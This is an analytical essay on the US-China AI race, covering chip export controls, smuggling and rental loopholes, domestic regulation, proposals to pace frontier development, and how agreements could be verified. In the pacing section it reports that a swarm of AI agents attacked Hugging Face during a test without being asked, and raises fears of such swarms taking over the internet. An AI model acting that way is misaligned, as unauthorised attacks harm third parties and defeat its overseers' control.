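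In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner presented this risk as a reason to race, arguing that a healthy lead would give the United States room to slow down when safety required it. Anthropic's worry about neck-and-neck competition is similar. The 2013 race model gives it some support, because in that model a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But this reasoning supports holding China back and using the lead to improve safety, not the Action Plan's conclusion that the United States should remove rules at home.

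The argument for racing also requires that whoever holds the lead can be trusted with it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Anthropic's case for democratic leadership depends on elected governments staying in control of the technology.

A lead over China does not help an American company that is racing another American company. In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were within one point of each other on Epoch AI's index. Even if China were two years behind, either company would lose ground to the other by pausing for six months, unless the government required both to pause.

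## Export controls

Advocates of racing want the US to move fast and to hold China back. Washington does the latter mainly through export controls, which limit the sale of specified goods or technology abroad. Since 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

### Why chips look easy to withhold

A government can withhold a product effectively if few companies make it and buyers have no good substitute. AI chips fit this description much better than AI models do. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC dominates manufacturing, and ASML dominates lithography (the printing of circuits). By Akimitsu's figures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for high-bandwidth memory is 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 firms of equal size. For cloud platforms it is 1,410, or about seven firms. Controlling models would therefore take the cooperation of dozens of companies,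 compared with a handful for chips.

Chips are also physical objects. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues, who consider compute unusually easy to govern because authorities can detect it, count it and deny people access to it. None of this is true of a published model's weights, which anyone can copy.

TSMC and ASML are not American, so the United States applies its export controls to them through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that under this rule, the United States claims authority over goods made entirely abroad if they result directly from American technology or software. In December 2024 it extended this claim to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and told exporters to presume that every machine contains one. In practice, the claim still depends on the cooperation of allied governments and companies.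 ASML expects to earn about 20% of this year's revenue in China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

The concentration of chipmaking technology in a few countries may not last. Akimitsu finds that China dominates several minerals because it built the refineries, not because it has most of the deposits. The same seems true of chips, since the Netherlands has no natural advantage in lithography. China can also invest in chipmaking, although it may need many years to catch up.

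### From a blocked chip to a weaker model

A ban on selling a chip weakens Chinese models only through a series of steps, each of which can fail:

1. The rule has to cover the chip. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits, and DeepSeek used H800s to train V3 and R1.
2. The chip has to stay out of China. Smugglers can send it through a third country.
3. Chinese firms have to be unable to use the chip elsewhere. They can rent chips in foreign data centres.
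4. China has to lack a good substitute. Huawei and other Chinese firms make AI chips, though they struggle to get advanced memory and equipment.
5. The shortage has to reach the laboratories that build frontier models. China could give its best laboratories priority and let other users go short.
6. Less compute has to mean a less capable model. Better methods, reproduced ideas and distillation can make up part of the difference.

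Even if several steps partly fail, the controls can still leave Chinese laboratories with less compute than they want, though more than Washington intended. The controls also work slowly, because a rule stops new purchases but firms keep the chips they already own, which last for years. DeepSeek released R1 more than two years after the first rule, but trained it on a type of chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so R1 is not a fair test of the later rules.

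### From the first rule to the H200

The controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to more chips, including the H800. It also barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries for entities headquartered in China.

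In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* tightened the controls on equipment and extended them to high-bandwidth memory. Without this memory, a fast processor is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive American goods only under licence.

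The Biden administration then tried to control where AI chips went worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. It also placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, and never enforced it.

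Policy on individual chips has changed direction several times. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip than the H800, to comply with the 2023 rule. In early 2025 the Trump administration banned it too. In July it allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Alleyne's *Trump* (2025). Beijing then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but now considers applications case by case if the chip stays below two limits. Its memory has to transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second, and its "total processing performance" (TPP) has to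 be under 21,000:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200, which has the same processing power but faster memory, falls under both limits, while Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips do not. An exporter can send China at most one chip for every two of the same model that American customers have received. It must also have a laboratory in the United States test the chips and show that these sales won't delay American orders.

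BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A seller was therefore more likely to get a licence to send H200s to Shanghai than to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia.

The new policy had little immediate effect. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reports that by mid-May none of the ten approved Chinese buyers had received an H200. In November, Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling the chip to China. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that month that the United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the most advanced. These reversals give Chinese firms reason not to rely on American suppliers, even when Washington permits a sale.

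### Closing the rental route

Chinese firms had begun renting time on chips they could not import. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the controls on China tightened. The 2023 rule did not specify whether chips were "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them.

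BIS moved against this in two stages. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. But it let existing data centres continue to use their chips. Then, on 16 November, BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

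- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP.
- Data centres already providing that much have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exporters need a licence for any sale of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is American-owned and the seller files monthly reports.
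- BIS formally abolished the Biden framework, including its control on model weights.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 chips. At the 25% utilisation assumed in the first section's cost example, 760 H100s would take about 20 months to do a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so a Chinese firm below the threshold could not train a competitive model that way. However, BIS adds up capacity across data centres only if they are linked, so a firm might still rent smaller amounts at many separate sites, which would be enough for some experiments and for serving users.

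The rule also exempts data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This protects a business that has little to do with frontier models. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption relies on BIS's ability to find out what customers do with them.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it once thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

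### Bills on chips and distillation

Congress is trying to make the controls harder to evade or relax. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills. The Chip Security Act would crack down on smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, which could resolve some of the doubts about the remote-access rule.

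All three bills gained support in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bills to the annual defence act, according to Eastland. The bills were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

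Lawmakers have made less progress on distillation. In April 2026, House Republicans proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the bill would have the government identify firms that improperly extract American models' abilities and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them. A milder bipartisan bill in October would develop federal guidance on stopping distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). As of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

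Penalties would probably deter large firms such as Alibaba more than start-ups, because large firms have more foreign business to lose. But blacklisting a firm would not by itself stop distillation. Chips have to cross a border, while distillers can collect a model's answers through thousands of accounts, and only the model's developer can notice.

### How many chips get through

Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's figure of 450,000 is within this range.

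The "third" leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. With Epoch AI's median in place of ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips, the chips inside China total about two million H100-equivalents, 33% of them smuggled. Adding rented chips raises the total to about three million and lowers the smuggled share to 22%. Across Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up 18% to 54% of the chips inside China, so they could be anything from a modest supplement to the largest single source.

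Trade records give some independent evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as one country recording where goods were made while the other records only their next stop.

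### What China can make itself

China's domestic chip production is growing but remains small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could drop to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. A drop of that size could happen with Huawei's output unchanged if Nvidia's quadrupled. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee.

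Chinese chipmakers look much stronger when measured by market share. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites the research firm TrendForce, which expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026 and the foreign share to fall from 34% to 21%. Both sets of figures can be right, because Huawei and its Chinese rivals are winning a market that Washington and Beijing have largely closed to Nvidia's best chips. They could hold a large share of that market whether or not China has enough compute.

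The best evidence that domestic chips can support advanced training is LongCat 2.0, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model that Meituan claims to have trained entirely on Chinese processors. The total number of parameters doesn't show how much compute this took. A common approximation counts only the active ones:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If LongCat 2.0 has 50 billion active parameters and Meituan trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the run would have needed about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. 5,000 H100s could perform that many in twelve weeks at 25% utilisation. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei have already supplied the equivalent of 200,000 H100s.

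These inputs are guesses, but they show that Meituan's claim is compatible with Epoch AI's low estimates. As in Heim's factory comparison, a country with few chips can still make one flagship model. But Meituan's claim doesn't show that Chinese chips are as easy to use as Nvidia's, or that LongCat 2.0 is close to the frontier.

### A preserved lead or a stronger rival

Both supporters and critics of export controls can cite the small gap between American and Chinese models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic used the gap to argue for tighter controls, on the grounds that Chinese firms were catching up through distillation. Critics can reply that China has caught up despite the controls. Neither argument is sufficient without an estimate of how large the gap would have been if there had been no controls.

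Critics also argue that the controls have pushed China to become self-reliant. Chan told The Korea Times that the biggest change since 2022 was China's growing confidence in its own chip supply. This may be why export controls hardly came up when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, although he had regularly raised them with President Biden.

The controls probably sped up China's search for substitutes, since they gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But China made technological self-reliance a national priority in its five-year plan of 2016, six years before the first rule. It also discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had allowed them. Lifting the controls would therefore not by itself return the Chinese market to Nvidia. And if Epoch AI's forecast is roughly right, domestic production will not make up for the lost imports before 2028.

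A more immediate drawback is retaliation. In September 2025 Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Both sides then suspended their measures in a truce, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the latest American rules. China had also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that suspension was due to expire in late November. Each government can therefore restrict supplies the other needs, which limits how far either can safely go with its own controls.

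### Whether the controls made Chinese AI more open

Export controls could encourage open-weight releases. A firm with too few chips to serve the world's users can publish its model and let them run it on their own chips, including Nvidia chips that the firm is not allowed to buy. Users may also improve the model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on benchmarks, though the advantage shrank as models got larger.

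To look for an effect of American policy, Jin and colleagues used data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted how often users "forked" a project, which means making their own copy of it, in the weeks around four events: the signing of the CHIPS Act in August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For projects related to language models, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among users they associated with China and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States:

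difference = 0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131 forks per project per week

They also compared language-model projects with other software. This helps control for anything that affected all Chinese programming at the time, but not for a surge of interest in language models alone.

The largest problem is how the study assigns users to countries. It has no location data, so it counts forks before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the study uses those times unchanged, the "Chinese" group covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. If forking increased evenly around the clock, the Chinese group would show three times the American increase. That can't fully explain a twelvefold difference, but it makes the size of the Chinese response very uncertain.

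The timing raises further doubts. Jin and colleagues measure changes from the week before each event. For the rule of 7 October 2022, that week seems to fall almost entirely within China's National Day holiday, so some increase was likely anyway. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, three and a half weeks after that month's export rule, and a popular Chinese model would attract forks with or without new controls. The CHIPS Act was mainly a subsidy for American chip factories, so a response to it would show little about export restrictions.

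The paper's evidence on research has a similar weakness. The paper subtracts the number of American papers on saving compute from the number of Chinese ones, and tracks how the difference changed after 2022. Suppose China had 100 such papers and the United States 80. If both numbers doubled along with all AI research, the difference would grow from 20 to 40 even if neither country had shifted its attention towards efficiency.

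Jin and colleagues mostly describe their results as associations, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. They show that interest in open models grew in China while the controls tightened, but they don't estimate how much of that growth would have happened anyway. Forks also only show what programmers copied, so they can't explain why companies such as Alibaba published their models.

China's openness has other plausible causes. Jin and colleagues themselves document that Chinese policy has encouraged open collaboration since 2015. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and argues that Chinese firms have now begun to profit from it. Lack of capital also contributes. The controls may have strengthened these motives, but firms sometimes choose profit over openness.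 Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed even though chips were still scarce.

### The gap without controls

The effect of the controls on model capability is hard to observe directly. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models starts in 2023, after the first rule, so it has no earlier period to compare with. A rough calculation is possible with the formula from the section on firms with less compute. If effective compute (chips multiplied by efficiency) grows 15-fold a year, a change in China's compute alters the lag by:

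change in months = 12 × ln(old compute ÷ new compute) ÷ ln(15)

The table starts from about 3.05 million H100-equivalents, which is ChinaTalk's total with Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips.

| Scenario | China's compute (H100-equivalents) | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggled chips | 2.39 million | 1.1 months longer |
| No chips rented abroad | 2.02 million | 1.8 months longer |
| Neither | 1.36 million | 3.6 months longer |
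| Twice as much compute | 6.10 million | 3.1 months shorter |

On these figures, stopping rentals would do more than stopping smuggling, although Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling ranges from 0.5 to 2.3 months. Stopping both would have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, because each cut removes a larger share of what is left.

The last row is a guess at what would have happened without controls. Doubling China's compute would give it about 30% of the world's total, and tripling it would give it nearly half, which its AI firms could hardly have afforded on their revenues. If chip production could not have grown to meet the extra demand, some of China's additional chips would have been ones that otherwise went to American buyers, and the controls' effect on the lag would have been about four months. Without controls, an average lag of seven months might therefore have been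 three or four.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a few months. It assumes that all of each country's chips go to its leading laboratories, and that Chinese firms would have worked just as hard on efficiency with plenty of chips. It also leaves out the longer-term effect on China's chip industry. If the controls lead to Huawei being able to supply Chinese laboratories in full sooner, the United States will have gained a few months in the 2020s but lost much of its leverage afterwards. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that Huawei is still some years away from this, but they extend only to 2030.

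## Regulation and international agreement

The United States can impose export controls and pass laws regulating American companies without China's consent, but a shared limit on AI development would need China to agree. Some people have concluded that the small number of frontier developers makes such rules easier to establish, while others have concluded that it makes them harder.

### Few developers, two rival states

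Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that concentration makes regulation easier because governments have few companies to inspect and bind. He expects regulators to be able to focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, since frontier training needs large, visible and expensive infrastructure. Each of the dual-use nuclear goods that supplier countries control has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Governments could also restrict advanced chip sales to companies that follow the rules, which would give even a reluctant developer a strong reason to comply.

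The opposite conclusion is that rivalry makes regulation harder, because each state fears that if it holds back, the other will overtake it. Having a single serious rival can make this worse, because any ground a country loses by slowing down goes to the state it fears most instead of being divided among several equal competitors.

Concentration helps regulators if frontier development keeps depending on compute that regulators can locate, if some authority can bind every developer, and if firms outside the rules can't soon match those inside. Belfield accepts that his proposals become much less compelling if more compute stops producing better models, if algorithms improve a great deal, or if firms can spread training over many sites. Some regulators give closer scrutiny to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is a weaker guide to a model's abilities now that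 more of the progress comes from compute at the time of use. A national government has authority over the developers in its territory, but no authority covers both American and Chinese developers.

Rivalry blocks rules when the winner's advantage is large compared with the harm both sides would suffer, neither side can check whether the other is complying, and compliance slows development. How much compliance slows development depends on the rule. A duty to report serious accidents slows it little, so a state loses little by complying even if its rival cheats. A limit on how fast models improve would directly restrict what the rivals are competing for.

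### The race as an argument against domestic rules

American politicians have also cited the rivalry with China to oppose purely domestic rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race, but the moratorium did not become law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the thinking behind the moratorium the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed matters more to national security than any risk oversight could reduce.

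Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects three assumptions he finds behind this belief: that a lead lasts, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

He disputes the idea of a lasting lead by citing a Stanford finding that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Percentage gaps depend heavily on the test, and on Epoch AI's index Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, without the gap closing. Still, a seven-month lag is short compared with a ten-year moratorium.

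On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. A 2017 review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But a carmaker has years to prepare for an emissions limit, whereas waiting three months for a safety test delays an AI developer by three months. The comparison with environmental rules works best for requirements that a company can meet without pausing development, such as publishing a risk assessment.

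The cost of such requirements does seem small. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules people have concretely proposed would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. Suppose that means 2% less effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the cost to the American lead is:

12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.98) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.09 months

That is less than three days. The 2% is a blogger's rough estimate, but even a 20% loss would amount to only about a month.

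Abiri also argues that deregulation makes a country less secure by removing checks on cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then on AI-assisted bioweapons, and eventually on systems that people may be unable to control. Much of this danger comes from a country's own models, so an American government would want some protection even if it were certain to stay ahead of China.

### National champions or open markets

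The race also affects how governments treat their largest AI companies. A government that wants national champions lets its biggest firms grow because it believes only they can compete with foreign rivals. The AI Now Institute complains that the arms-race framing wins these firms government support, which is partly a criticism of this policy. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a CSET brief, argues for open markets.

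Corrigan accepts some of the argument for champions. Large companies spend more on research, and their size helps them compete abroad. Too much competition can also discourage innovation, because it lowers profits and lets rivals copy new products quickly. He cites a study that found an "inverted U", in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. But large firms mostly improve what they already sell, while small ones have more reason to introduce something that disrupts the market.

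His main example is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. AT&T's profits paid for some of the most important inventions of the twentieth century, but the company kept others, including the answering machine, off the market because it feared they would harm its business. A 1956 antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. So a champion can be good at inventing technology and still be slow to let others use it. That is a serious drawback if, as Ding argues, countries gain power from a technology mainly by spreading it.

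Corrigan also fears a "digital monoculture" in which a few American firms build nearly identical models with the same blind spots. He suggests that a more varied industry might have produced a competitor like DeepSeek in the United States. This is speculative, and the American frontier has not been closed to newcomers. Anthropic has overtaken much richer companies, although it still rents most of its chips. Corrigan lists four chokepoints that incumbents can use against competitors: computing resources, data, access to models, and distribution channels. He recommends more competition among compute providers, help for smaller developers, and open distribution channels.

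Corrigan's wish for more developers conflicts with the hope that concentration makes regulation easy, since Belfield's inspectors benefit from having few. Belfield considers a single partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out all their frontier training, which would be the extreme case of a champion. A government could avoid some of the conflict by encouraging competition among cloud providers and firms that build on existing models, while holding the few developers of the most capable models to common rules.

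### How large a lead is enough

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

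Amodei proposes pacing frontier AI development, not halting it. He wants outside evaluators to have permanent, employee-like access to each frontier company, and Anthropic agreed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

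Companies that agree to slow down are also agreeing to compete less, which antitrust law may forbid. Amodei wants a waiver for such agreements, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that laws take time, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. A law would be safer than a private agreement, although large companies can influence laws too.

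Amodei accepts that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian replies that this goal sets no point at which a government may start to slow down, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

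Qian also thinks that people in Washington keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about, such as electricity and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese developers are short of chips rather than power. As for data, laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian concludes that neither of these two advantages could change the balance much during a slowdown.

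How large a lead is enough depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how fast the rival moves in the meantime:

lead after a pause = lead before it − (months of pause × rival's pace)

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and its laboratories pause for six. The table covers two cases, one in which they stop improving their models and one in which they keep improving them but release nothing new. Leads are in months of progress at today's speed, and a pace of 1 means the rival continues as before.

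| What American laboratories do for six months | China's pace | Lead of the best released model | Lead of the best internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop improving models | 1 | 1 month | 1 month |
| Stop improving models | 0.5 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Hold back releases | 1 | 1 month | 7 months |
| Hold back releases | 0.5 | 4 months | 10 months |

The United States stays ahead in every case, but barely if it stops development and China continues at full speed. China would probably slow down too, because its laboratories rely on following American ones. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by pacing development, but probably not all of it, and that delaying releases might widen the true gap. But the half-speed figure is only an illustration, and China might not slow down much until it had nearly caught up.

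If American laboratories stopped and China continued at full speed, published measurements would give little warning that China was catching up. The usual backward-looking gap would stay at seven months throughout the pause, because China would be passing levels that American models had reached seven months earlier. It would drop to one month about a month after American development resumed.

The result also depends on when the pause begins. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when Moonshot AI released it in July. If American laboratories had stopped that day for six months and China had continued at full speed, China would have ended up about a month and a half ahead.

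Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If a rival continued at full speed, that delay would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same lead Anthropic hoped for in *2028*. A seven-month lead would cover a one-year delay only if China slowed to little more than half speed. A government can therefore answer Qian's question once it has decided how long it wants to slow down. The present lead is probably too short for the delays Amodei has in mind unless China cooperates.

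Amodei's plan may make that cooperation harder to get, since the United States would have to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The New Indian Express column applies a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which includes a case where the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not if it merely has fewer chips. On that model, showing Beijing evidence of the dangers would do more to bring about a mutual slowdown than tighter export controls, although Amodei writes far more about the controls in his essay.

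### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China Daily reported on 21 September, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), that American and Chinese officials had discussed AI at trade consultations. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The ministry said it respected Washington's wording but kept using "artificial intelligence".

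Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In November he said the two countries were setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

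On 19 November, three days after the US government tightened its rules on rented chips, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In a speech the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

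None of this limits what developers may build. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An incident channel is still a sensible place to start, because it slows neither side down. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Chan suggested accidents that cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

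The channel depends on domestic regulation. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The US government can't warn China about an accident that an American company hasn't reported. Secrecy by the Chinese government could be just as damaging. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests that after a major incident China might close itself off instead of sharing what happened, as it did with Covid-19.

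### China's own proposals

China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. Its foreign ministry calls the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is part of the same effort. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump told the same gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

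Xi's appeal does not mean China would accept Amodei's plan. China Daily called the plan a "self-serving bid for profit". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, which saw it as an attempt to keep China down through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks China takes AI risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem.

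The two governments may also have different risks in mind. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned of cyberattacks and data leaks, but also of threats to the country's political and ideological security, The New Indian Express reported in September. The two governments could agree to keep AI "safe" while disagreeing about whether safety includes controlling what people say. UN leadership would not settle this, because it mainly concerns who makes the rules, rather than what developers would have to do or who would check their compliance.

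### What inspectors would have to see

Amodei's essay sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He uses SALT, the American-Soviet talks that led to limits on missiles, as the model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. The New Indian Express column objects that nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

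According to the column, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is more instructive. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests, which they could not detect. By the same logic, an early AI agreement would cover only what outsiders can see, such as very large data centres or harm that has already happened.

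To see more, governments would need new tools. Belfield proposes introducing them in stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity in a registry, and auditors check at random that chips are where the registry places them.
2. Developers tell their government about large training runs in advance, and the biggest data centres file usage reports.
3. Auditors send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a run that nobody reported.
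4. Inspectors visit data centres to look for tampering.
5. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, monitors the national systems, and only countries that comply can import advanced chips.

The puzzles would show an auditor whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing, so companies could keep their methods secret.

The registry would be hardest to apply to chips that already exist. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China are 1.31 million H100-equivalents apart. A run that reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, at 25% utilisation, needs:

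10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 112 million chip-hours

112 million ÷ (90 × 24) ≈ 52,000 H100s

The uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips alone therefore amounts to enough chips for 25 such runs at once. A cluster of 52,000 chips would be hard to hide because it needs a large building and a lot of power and cooling. But inspectors would still have to get inside to find out what it was doing.

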